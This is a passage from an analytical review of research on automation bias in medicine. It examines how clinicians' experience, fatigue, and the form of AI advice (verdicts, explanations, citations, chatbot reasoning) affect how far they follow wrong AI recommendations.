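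An hour of training didn't close the gap between crowd workers and experts on every question. It may have helped the crowd workers judge warmth, but on whether the supporter had tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings, their agreement with the experts was 0.51, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.74 to 0.84. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts with only written instructions and a few examples. It had only the text to judge from, so much of what the experts respond to must be visible in the wording.

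Experts' judgments are harder to verify for empathy than for law or medicine. For six of the questions, the people who had described their problems also reported how the replies made them feel. The crowd's ratings came closer to those reports than the experts' did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues warn that this closer match may partly reflect politeness, which could lead both the crowd and the people seeking support to give generous ratings. But the experts could also be applying standards from communication theory that the people in distress don't share, and so marking down replies that comforted them.

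## Seniority and fatigue in clinicians given wrong machine advice

Radiologists can often check their readings against a known answer, which experts who rate empathy can't do. A panel of specialists can decide in advance whether a scan shows an aneurysm, and researchers can then give other clinicians a wrong reading from a machine and see who accepts it. The machines in these experiments show a category, a percentage or a coloured mark on the image, and have no name, tone or manners.

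The experiments are a useful baseline because a radiologist who gives up a correct reading over a coloured mark can't be responding to charm. Her change of mind shows how far she defers to a machine's verdict alone. If long experience did nothing to reduce that deference, it would be hard to see why it would help against a machine that was also likeable.

If experience does help, though, the benefit may not carry over to a warm chatbot. A radiologist can check a marked spot and see that it is a harmless loop in a blood vessel, but a sympathetic explanation may come with nothing she can check in this way. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the reviewed studies did not test this directly. None of the experiments below varied an AI's friendliness.

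The way an AI presents its advice can matter even without a persona. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays, with explanations that concerned either the particular X-ray or the AI in general. The type of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy and trust, even when they were unaware of it.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

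Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after a breast scan. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

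The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which published the study.

| Radiologists | Number | Right advice | Wrong advice | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
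| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, but not when it was wrong. Accuracy fell 23 percentage points less among the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, than among the inexperienced ones. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 8 to 38 points for that difference, assuming each radiologist's scores with right and wrong advice were unrelated. The very experienced group's drop was also smaller when measured in odds. The odds of a correct rating were about 16 times as high with right advice as with wrong advice among inexperienced radiologists, compared with 5.6 times among the very experienced.

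Dratsch and colleagues also directly compared how the groups responded to suggestions that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was. The inexperienced radiologists followed these significantly more than either of the other groups did.

Still, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. Moderate experience made almost no difference, since accuracy fell only 3.4 points less in that group than in the inexperienced one.

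The experiment also didn't have radiologists rate the mammograms without AI, so each drop combines the help they got from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. In a hypothetical case where the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 40% of the mammograms correctly on their own and the very experienced 60%, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 20 and 14.5 points respectively, a difference of less than 6 points instead of 23. Most of the apparent protection would then come from the inexperienced radiologists having gained more from right advice.

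Sánchez points out two other limits. The system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. Some radiologists may have learned to distrust the system because it was wrong so often, in which case they would defer more to a more accurate one.

### False alarms and missed cancers

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the program had marked something harmless. The table shows how often the radiologists were certain that these spots were not aneurysms.

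| Readers (three in each group) | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in their first year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 40 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 13 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0 |

The groups were about equally certain without AI, so a difference in initial certainty can't explain the pattern. With AI, the residents recommended an MRI follow-up for 21 of the false alarms, up from 9, while the neuroradiologists recommended one for 6, down from 8. The neuroradiologists read the scans 23% faster with the program, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

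However, three neuroradiologists are too few to show that specialists in general are immune. With 30 readings, a real drop of about 20 points could appear as no change. Kim and colleagues also tested each group separately and did not test whether the groups differed.

These specialists resisted wrong advice better than the most experienced mammogram readers, possibly because their evidence was clearer. A neuroradiologist can inspect a marked spot and recognise a loop in a vessel, whereas choosing a BI-RADS category is a judgement of degree. This fits Chaiken and Maheswaran's finding that a source's reputation sways careful readers mainly when the evidence is ambiguous.

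Another experiment also fits this explanation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases with the scans described in words. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and residents were randomly shown a right or a wrong one. Residents in their first three years recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases with right estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Residents in their fourth or fifth year did so in 90.7% of cases with right estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

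These senior residents had much less experience than the radiologists with more than 15 years of practice, yet wrong advice barely affected them. Their task may have been easier, because ChatGPT had written each case to fit a diagnosis and they didn't have to interpret an image. Someone who knew the rules could work out the answer and ignore the estimate. Each group had ten residents, so the exact size of the contrast is uncertain.

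Specialists may find it harder to notice what an AI has left out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. The readers were professionals doing their usual task, but the study was small and had no less experienced group for comparison. Kim and colleagues chose scans with false alarms and didn't test missed aneurysms. Many of their readers assumed the program's makers had designed it to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss.

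Clinicians may also go along with an AI they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Greater expertise wouldn't remove that reason to defer.

### Experience in primary care and radiography

Outside specialist radiology, the benefit of experience looks smaller. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians on 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it. They judged all the photographs unaided, then immediately judged them again with probabilities from a made-up AI, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of them.

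On the three photographs with wrong advice, the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points, more than any other group's. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

| Clinical experience | Alone | With wrong advice | Drop in points | Right answers kept after wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice |
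|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 42% | 48% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 45% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 48% | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 53% | 60% |

The conclusion seems to come from a measure of automation bias that divides the number of right answers people gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept. This ratio was 1.2 across all participants (174 to 148) and 0.9 for the most experienced physicians. Hedman and colleagues count only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, but a ratio of 0.9 still means that these physicians gave up about 47% of their right answers after wrong advice. The last two columns of the table convert this ratio, and a similar one for right advice, into percentages.

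Experience looks more protective in the percentages than in the drops in accuracy. The most experienced physicians lost more points partly because they had more right answers to lose. They kept a somewhat larger share of their right answers than the students did and also corrected more of their wrong ones, so they seem to have been slightly more discerning, not just more suspicious. Their advantage in resisting wrong advice was about 11 percentage points, but it is based on three photographs and nobody tested it directly.

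Some participants would also have changed their answers on a second look without any AI. A student who guesses right on a hard photograph may well guess wrong the next time. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show how this inconsistency can mislead researchers. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more from AI when the study measured their unaided skill and their gain on the same X-rays, but the link was no longer significant when it used different X-rays for the two measurements. Hedman and colleagues would have needed a group that judged the photographs twice without AI to separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

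Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. They used a real AI that got only 12 of the 21 examinations right. Participants saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on and then its verdict. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 and 14.7 points.

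Students also said more often than radiographers that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (32.7% of responses against 19.3%). That is consistent with qualified staff being modestly better protected, but the accuracy figures can't establish that they were. Each person judged only three examinations, so the final scores with a wrong AI come from 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. The margin of error on the difference between those two scores alone is about 20 points. More than 40% of participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone, which may have made the AI's opinion more useful to everyone.

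### Radiologists and other physicians

*Do as AI say* tests task expertise more directly by comparing how physicians from different specialties diagnose chest X-rays. Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also look at chest X-rays but have less training in them. Each physician diagnosed eight cases, six with right advice and two with wrong.

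Among the radiologists, 27.5% misjudged both cases that came with wrong advice, and 28.3% got both right. Among the other physicians, the shares were 41.7% and 17.3%. The table's approximate accuracy with wrong advice comes from these shares. Its accuracy with right advice comes from adding the gap between the two that *Do as AI say* reports for each group.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gap in points |
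|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 40.1 |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 75% | 38% | 37.5 |

The radiologists made fewer errors than the other physicians whether the advice was right or wrong, but both groups' accuracy fell by about the same amount when the advice was wrong. The radiologists led by 12 points when the advice was wrong and by slightly more when it was right, so their lead is not evidence that expertise protected them from wrong advice.

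As in the mammogram experiment, nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so the gaps combine the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. If the radiologists would have done well on their own, most of their gap would be harm. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor any other characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted which physicians would be misled.

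The radiologists judged the quality of the advice better than the other physicians did. They rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when it supposedly came from an AI rather than a human radiologist, but this did not significantly affect their diagnoses. A survey of their opinions would have made them look more resistant to the AI than they were.

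The AI label is close to a pure cue, because the advice was the same whichever source it was attributed to. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the label raised radiologists' confidence in their own diagnoses by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, and other physicians' confidence by only 0.06. In the other experiment, it lowered radiologists' opinion of the advice. Neither result suggests that task expertise makes physicians indifferent to a machine's authority. The difference between radiologists and other physicians may be due to chance, at least for the quality ratings, where it is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

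Physicians seem to respond to human authority in a similar way. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the second may know the first's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the two agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced, and less often when the second reader was. This may partly be deference to seniority, but experienced first readers may also be right more often. The difference had no visible effect on the quality of the service.

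### Why the wider research gives a mixed picture

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI. Eleven of these examined whether expertise affected what clinicians did with the AI's recommendations. Experts followed the AI less than novices did in four of the eleven, and the other seven found no clear relationship. In four of the five studies that measured clinicians' opinions of AI, experts trusted it less or found it less helpful than novices did.

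This count is hard to interpret, partly because small studies could have missed a sizeable effect. Most of the eleven studies also measured agreement with all the AI's advice, good or bad.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors who saw an AI's recommendation chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patients without it.

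Years of experience was unrelated to how closely doctors followed the AI's recommended fluid dose. For the other drug, more experienced doctors chose doses slightly closer to the AI's, but experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation. This shows that senior doctors were about as easy to influence as junior ones, but because there is no agreed best dose for sepsis, it doesn't show that they were as easy to mislead.

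Yu and colleagues had a larger sample, with 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases with known answers, and asked who benefited from AI. Years of experience didn't predict the benefit, and neither did specialising in chest radiology or having used AI tools before. The AI's errors mattered more, as inaccurate predictions made the radiologists' judgements worse. But they measured the overall effect of AI help, and a senior radiologist who ignored both right and wrong advice could end up with the same overall benefit as a junior who followed both.

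Jackson and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 30 clinicians, which rules out the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. Those two experiments and the study of 20 residents contain the clearest signs that seniority protects clinicians. The larger experiments, with 86 to 265 participants, show little or no protection.

This may partly be because small studies are more likely to attract attention when they happen to find a striking contrast. The studies also define seniority differently. Kim and colleagues compared first-year residents with neuroradiologists, while Yu and colleagues divided radiologists at six years of experience. A benefit that comes mainly from the first few years of training, or from a narrow specialism, would show up in the first comparison and could disappear in the second. But that wouldn't explain the mammogram results, where the benefit appeared only in the most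 experienced group.

Professors of ear medicine resisted an AI's advice more than residents did, but this did not help them much. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. However, the AI was usually right. Final diagnoses were correct 96% of the time when clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis, but in only 11 of 26 cases when professors rejected it.

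### What fatigue does to radiologists

Persuasion theory makes it plausible that tired experts defer more to machines, as people often assume, because checking a recommendation takes effort and a tired clinician has less to spare. But most of the measurements concern how fatigue affects radiologists who work without AI.

Some of these studies find more errors late in a shift. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, one study found that radiologists' errors occurred an average of nine hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. Another found that the rate of major discrepancies, or serious disagreements over a report, was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. For MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.23%, an increase of about half but only eight more discrepancies per 10,000 scans. Night shifts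 may also bring sicker patients and leave fewer colleagues to consult, so fatigue may not account for all of the increase.

Krupinski and colleagues measured fatigue more directly by having radiologists read 60 bone examinations at the start and end of a working day. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the radiologists had more trouble focusing their eyes and detected fewer fractures at the end of the day. The decline was larger among residents than among senior radiologists, which suggests that experience may partly protect against fatigue itself. Older studies of chest X-rays conflict, and some found no change between early and late readings.

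*Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) examined 1,006 hospital X-rays and found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts. Specialists were right more often than residents in the evening and at night (93% against 87%), but this difference wasn't significant either.

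A later *Correction* to the paper says that residents made more errors on night shifts than on other shifts. It also attributes a cluster of missed diagnoses between 3 and 5 p.m. to fatigue. But subtle findings were most common between 3 and 4 p.m., so the cause may have been harder X-rays instead.

Working conditions can also offset the effect of the time of day. In an emergency department described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected slightly fewer reports from night shifts than from day shifts, though the difference wasn't significant. Radiologists there wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, worked no more than 12 hours at a stretch and had a full day's rest before each night shift. Time of day is therefore a poor measure of how tired someone is. In their review *Fatigue in radiology*, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019)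 treat it as an open question which measures of fatigue are associated with errors.

### Whether tired clinicians defer more to AI

One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues comes closer to the question, because it combined time pressure with AI. Time limits made clinicians' diagnoses worse when they worked alone. With AI, they relied on its advice and did as well as clinicians who had no time limit. This suggests AI can make up for a heavy workload when its advice is good. The same reliance would presumably do harm when the advice is wrong, but the review doesn't report a test of that, or a comparison of senior and junior clinicians under pressure. Time pressure also isn't the same as fatigue, since a rested radiologist may be in a hurry.

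In the mammogram experiment, radiologists read faster as the session went on, regardless of experience. They may have been getting tired, getting used to the software or starting to trust it, but reading time alone can't show which.

Fatigue could also make clinicians defer less. People who see many computer warnings may start dismissing them unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. A tired radiologist might accept an AI's finding that a scan is normal, because that lets her move on, but dismiss an AI's mark on a scan that would require a closer look. Both choices would save her effort, but she would be deferring to the AI only in the first. Researchers would therefore need to record whether accepting the advice means more work or less.

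None of the studies described here varied fatigue, AI advice and seniority together. A suitable experiment would have junior and senior radiologists read similar sets of scans early and late in a shift, with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. It could show whether wrong advice does more harm late in the shift, and whether the increase in harm is smaller for senior radiologists.

Such an experiment would have to be large. The comparison for wrong advice alone needs eight groups of judgements, from juniors and seniors, early and late, with and without the advice. With 200 independent judgements in each group and error rates like those in the invented example of lay raters and experts, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. Hospitals that already use AI could collect far more readings from their records, but they would have to find out afterwards when the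 AI had been wrong and adjust for differences between day and night patients.

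## Trials of physicians working with chatbot answers

A coloured mark on a scan gives a physician little beyond a verdict, whereas a chatbot can also list the findings and explain why they fit that verdict. The explanation may contain useful evidence, but its fluency is also a confidence cue. Several recent trials gave physicians chatbot answers that were sometimes wrong, and three of them also varied how the AI presented its answer.

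### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Half, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to read the advice, and everyone could also use ordinary diagnostic resources.

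Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 points. The trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), which estimates what the gap would have been if the groups had matched on the characteristics in the statistical model. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put more of the able ones in one group. The adjustment made the gap larger, so the physicians offered the flawed advice probably had a slight advantage on those characteristics.

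The 14-point difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because the scores also include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, those who consulted it lost roughly 40 points on the flawed cases. Both estimates assume that the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, but an obvious error in one case might have made a physician distrust sound advice in the next, which would have lowered scores on the other cases too.

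Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earn points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A physician could therefore gain or lose many points by copying ChatGPT's list of findings without being convinced by it. The final diagnosis is a better measure of belief, and flawed advice lowered its accuracy at least as much as it lowered the total score. Accuracy was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

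The result shows that wrong advice can still do substantial harm after physicians have had 20 hours of AI training. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because every participant received it. The same is true of *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in which all 60 participants had been trained. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign the training at random and test people on both right and wrong advice, since a course can make people more suspicious of advice without improving their judgement.

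### Is it the machine or the misinformation?

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter may also look for the disease it names. On this reading, the effect Qazi and colleagues found comes from plausible misinformation and is not specific to chatbots.

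The trial can't show whether physicians trust flawed advice more when it comes from a chatbot, because both groups had advice from ChatGPT. Testing this would require a group that read the same flawed recommendations, word for word, as the opinion of a human colleague. There would be reason to speak of automation bias only if that group's scores fell less. The best existing evidence suggests that the source makes little difference. In *Do as AI say*, physicians' diagnoses were about equally accurate whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist.

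A group with no advice would also help, because without one the 14 points combine the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, as in the mammogram experiment. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a chatbot with physicians who had only conventional resources, but it tested whether the chatbot helps overall, not what effect its errors have.

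Even if the reply is right, a confident, well-organised paragraph might still mislead physicians, whoever they think wrote it. Testing that requires another group that sees the same wrong diagnosis without the paragraph.

### A nudge in colour

A follow-up trial with 72 physicians varied how the advice looked. Its registry record, *Mitigating automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning using behavioral nudges*, describes six cases with recommendations from a language model, half of them containing deliberate errors. The control group could read the recommendations in the standard format. The other group first saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, then saw a coloured confidence signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence.

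This nudge replaces one confidence cue with another that might be more accurate. Any benefit would be hard to interpret because the nudge has two parts and the trial didn't test them separately. Also, if red appears mainly beside the planted errors, physicians can do well by doubting the red answers, without any better judgement. In a hospital, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so the colours would have to come from the model's estimate of its own reliability. A wrong answer marked as high-confidence could then mislead physicians more than an unmarked one.

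The trial was also small enough that it could easily have missed a benefit of less than about 6 points, which is nearly half the size of the harm in the first trial. It had an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point benefit, assuming that the groups were equal in size and that scores varied as much as they did among the first 44 physicians.

### Does the explanation add to the verdict?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the form of the advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a short statement, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of its reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

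The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's first choice. Where an entry is a range, one end is the rate for cases with a sound explanation and the other is the rate for cases with a faulty one.

| Form of advice | Average words | Model's accuracy | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short statement | 63 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
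| Ranked list | 209 | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points above those who worked alone and 7.2 above those who saw the short statement. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. There was no clear difference between the reasoning and the short statement in how often radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning may have been more accurate partly because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In the cases where all three forms of answer were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

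The step-by-step reasoning was three times as long as the short statement and arranged as an argument, yet it didn't noticeably lead radiologists into more errors. That is mildly reassuring about the effect of manner, but the model made only four errors in the step-by-step form and five in the short one, not all on the same cases. The ranked list's high figure may also depend on which errors the model made, if its seven happened to be more tempting. Spitzer and colleagues suggest instead that a list of five looks complete and discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

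Radiologists tended to do best with the reasoning, whether they had less or more than 12 years in the field. Specialists also gained 13 points from it on cases in their own subspecialty. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether senior radiologists were harder to mislead.

### Lay people and family doctors reading explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, come closest to the four-cell test because they randomly varied the explanation for both lay people and physicians. The AI gave its verdict and a confidence figure, either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

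The 623 lay participants had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how the participants' accuracy changed after they saw its advice.

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
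| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they lost 4.8 points more with the explanation than with the bare verdict, after adjustment (interval 0.3 to 9.3). In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half didn't match the other. The mole was irregular, so a lay reader who checked the photograph would have seen that the claim was true. The effect therefore reflects both the explanation's manner and its content.

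The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph from an open list. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation, but this is weak evidence that they resisted the AI's errors. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few right answers to lose, and a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not have changed the accuracy figure. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the physicians resisted the errors, and headlines about the published version in *Nature Medicine* repeated that conclusion.

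In a comparison with 320 medical students on the same task, more students than physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as never giving a right answer when the AI was wrong (p = 0.037). This may not show that expertise protects against deference, because the students may simply have known less dermatology. People who don't know the disease can fit the definition even if they ignore the AI. Each participant saw two or three wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong, assuming they were no harder than the rest.

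Xu and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's, so comparing the two orders is fairer. Among physicians who got written explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share who were deferential by 19 points, the largest increase for any form of explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance. It may be, but with 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, each had about 19, so the increase amounts to around four people.

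The study also gave weak evidence that physicians benefit less from written explanations than lay people do. Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the verdict alone, the reverse of the lay pattern. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Written explanations clearly helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy more closely than they did without AI.

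Specialists may be less affected by chatbot advice of any kind. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The specialists may have had less to learn from the model, or they may have been reluctant to listen to it.

### Citations that seemed to support the answer

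*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the citation study by Chanda and colleagues, took a professional kind of confidence cue and recorded what each physician made of it. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. Each question had three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
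2. She saw the answer chosen by CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. She rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer.
3. She kept her answer or changed it.

Every answer came with citations, and an answer counted as unsupported if the physician judged that none of the cited passages supported it. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a source's reputation couldn't have influenced the physicians. They also told physicians to judge support separately from their own view of whether CORA was right, and repeated this instruction above every rating.

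Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. That average conceals two behaviours, which the study measures separately:

adoption of right advice = switches to CORA's answer ÷ cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right

resistance to wrong advice = right answers kept ÷ cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong

Each measure counts only the cases in which following or ignoring the advice could change the outcome. An ideal evaluator would score 100% on both. Someone who copied all of CORA's answers would score 100% on adoption and zero on resistance, while someone who ignored CORA would score zero on adoption and 100% on resistance.

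| | At least one citation seemed supportive | None did | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The groups are small. The 95% interval for 8 of 23 (35%) runs from 17% to 53%, and the figure would have moved by 13 points if three decisions had gone the other way. Even so, chance alone is not a plausible explanation for the gap between 35% and 92%.

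The cause is much less certain, because nobody assigned the support at random. The well-supported errors may simply have been more plausible. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted her own choice could have read an ambiguous passage as support and then switched. Her rating would then be a sign that she was changing her mind, not the reason for it. Physicians often disagreed about whether a citation was supportive, so the ratings depend partly on the reader. Chaiken and Maheswaran similarly found that people interpret mixed evidence to fit what they already expect.

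Reconsidering alone seems to have contributed little to the physicians' improvement. All 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right, and none came in the 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong. Reconsidering may account for some of the harm, though. Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 after wrong advice from CORA and six after CORA had agreed with their right answer.

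These physicians missed more right answers through distrust than through credulity. They rejected 61 correct recommendations that would have fixed their errors, and abandoned 17 correct answers after CORA gave a wrong recommendation. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so a physician who copied it every time would have scored above the group's average of 82.6%. With a less accurate system, credulity would account for a larger share of the missed answers.

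Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency, and three were still residents. Accuracy improved at every level of experience, but that doesn't show whether senior physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The study could hardly have tested this with 48 relevant cases among 46 physicians, about one each.

### Trust in an AI that looks things up

Citations also stood out in a study of agentic AI, meaning a model that can search the literature, inspect part of an image or run a calculation without being told to. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared three models' answers to 315 cases with images, without knowing which model had produced which answer. The models were OpenAI's o3 with its tools switched on, which was the agentic one, o3 without tools, and the older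 GPT-4o.

The physicians judged the agentic model's reasoning more trustworthy in 265 cases. Yan and colleagues used the physicians' notes and the model's logs to identify the main reason for each preference. In 119 cases the model had cited literature or guidelines, in 69 it had pointed to the relevant part of the image, in 66 it had corrected its own mistake, and in 11 it had used a clinical calculator.

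One case shows why a physician might value the search. A young woman with poorly controlled asthma has a racing heart, and the model without tools recommends adenosine, the usual first treatment. The agentic model also starts with adenosine, but it looks up whether the drug is safe in asthma and switches to verapamil, citing a guideline as evidence that a physician could check.

Citations did not always help. In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the agentic model's reasoning, the model had found real literature but misapplied it.

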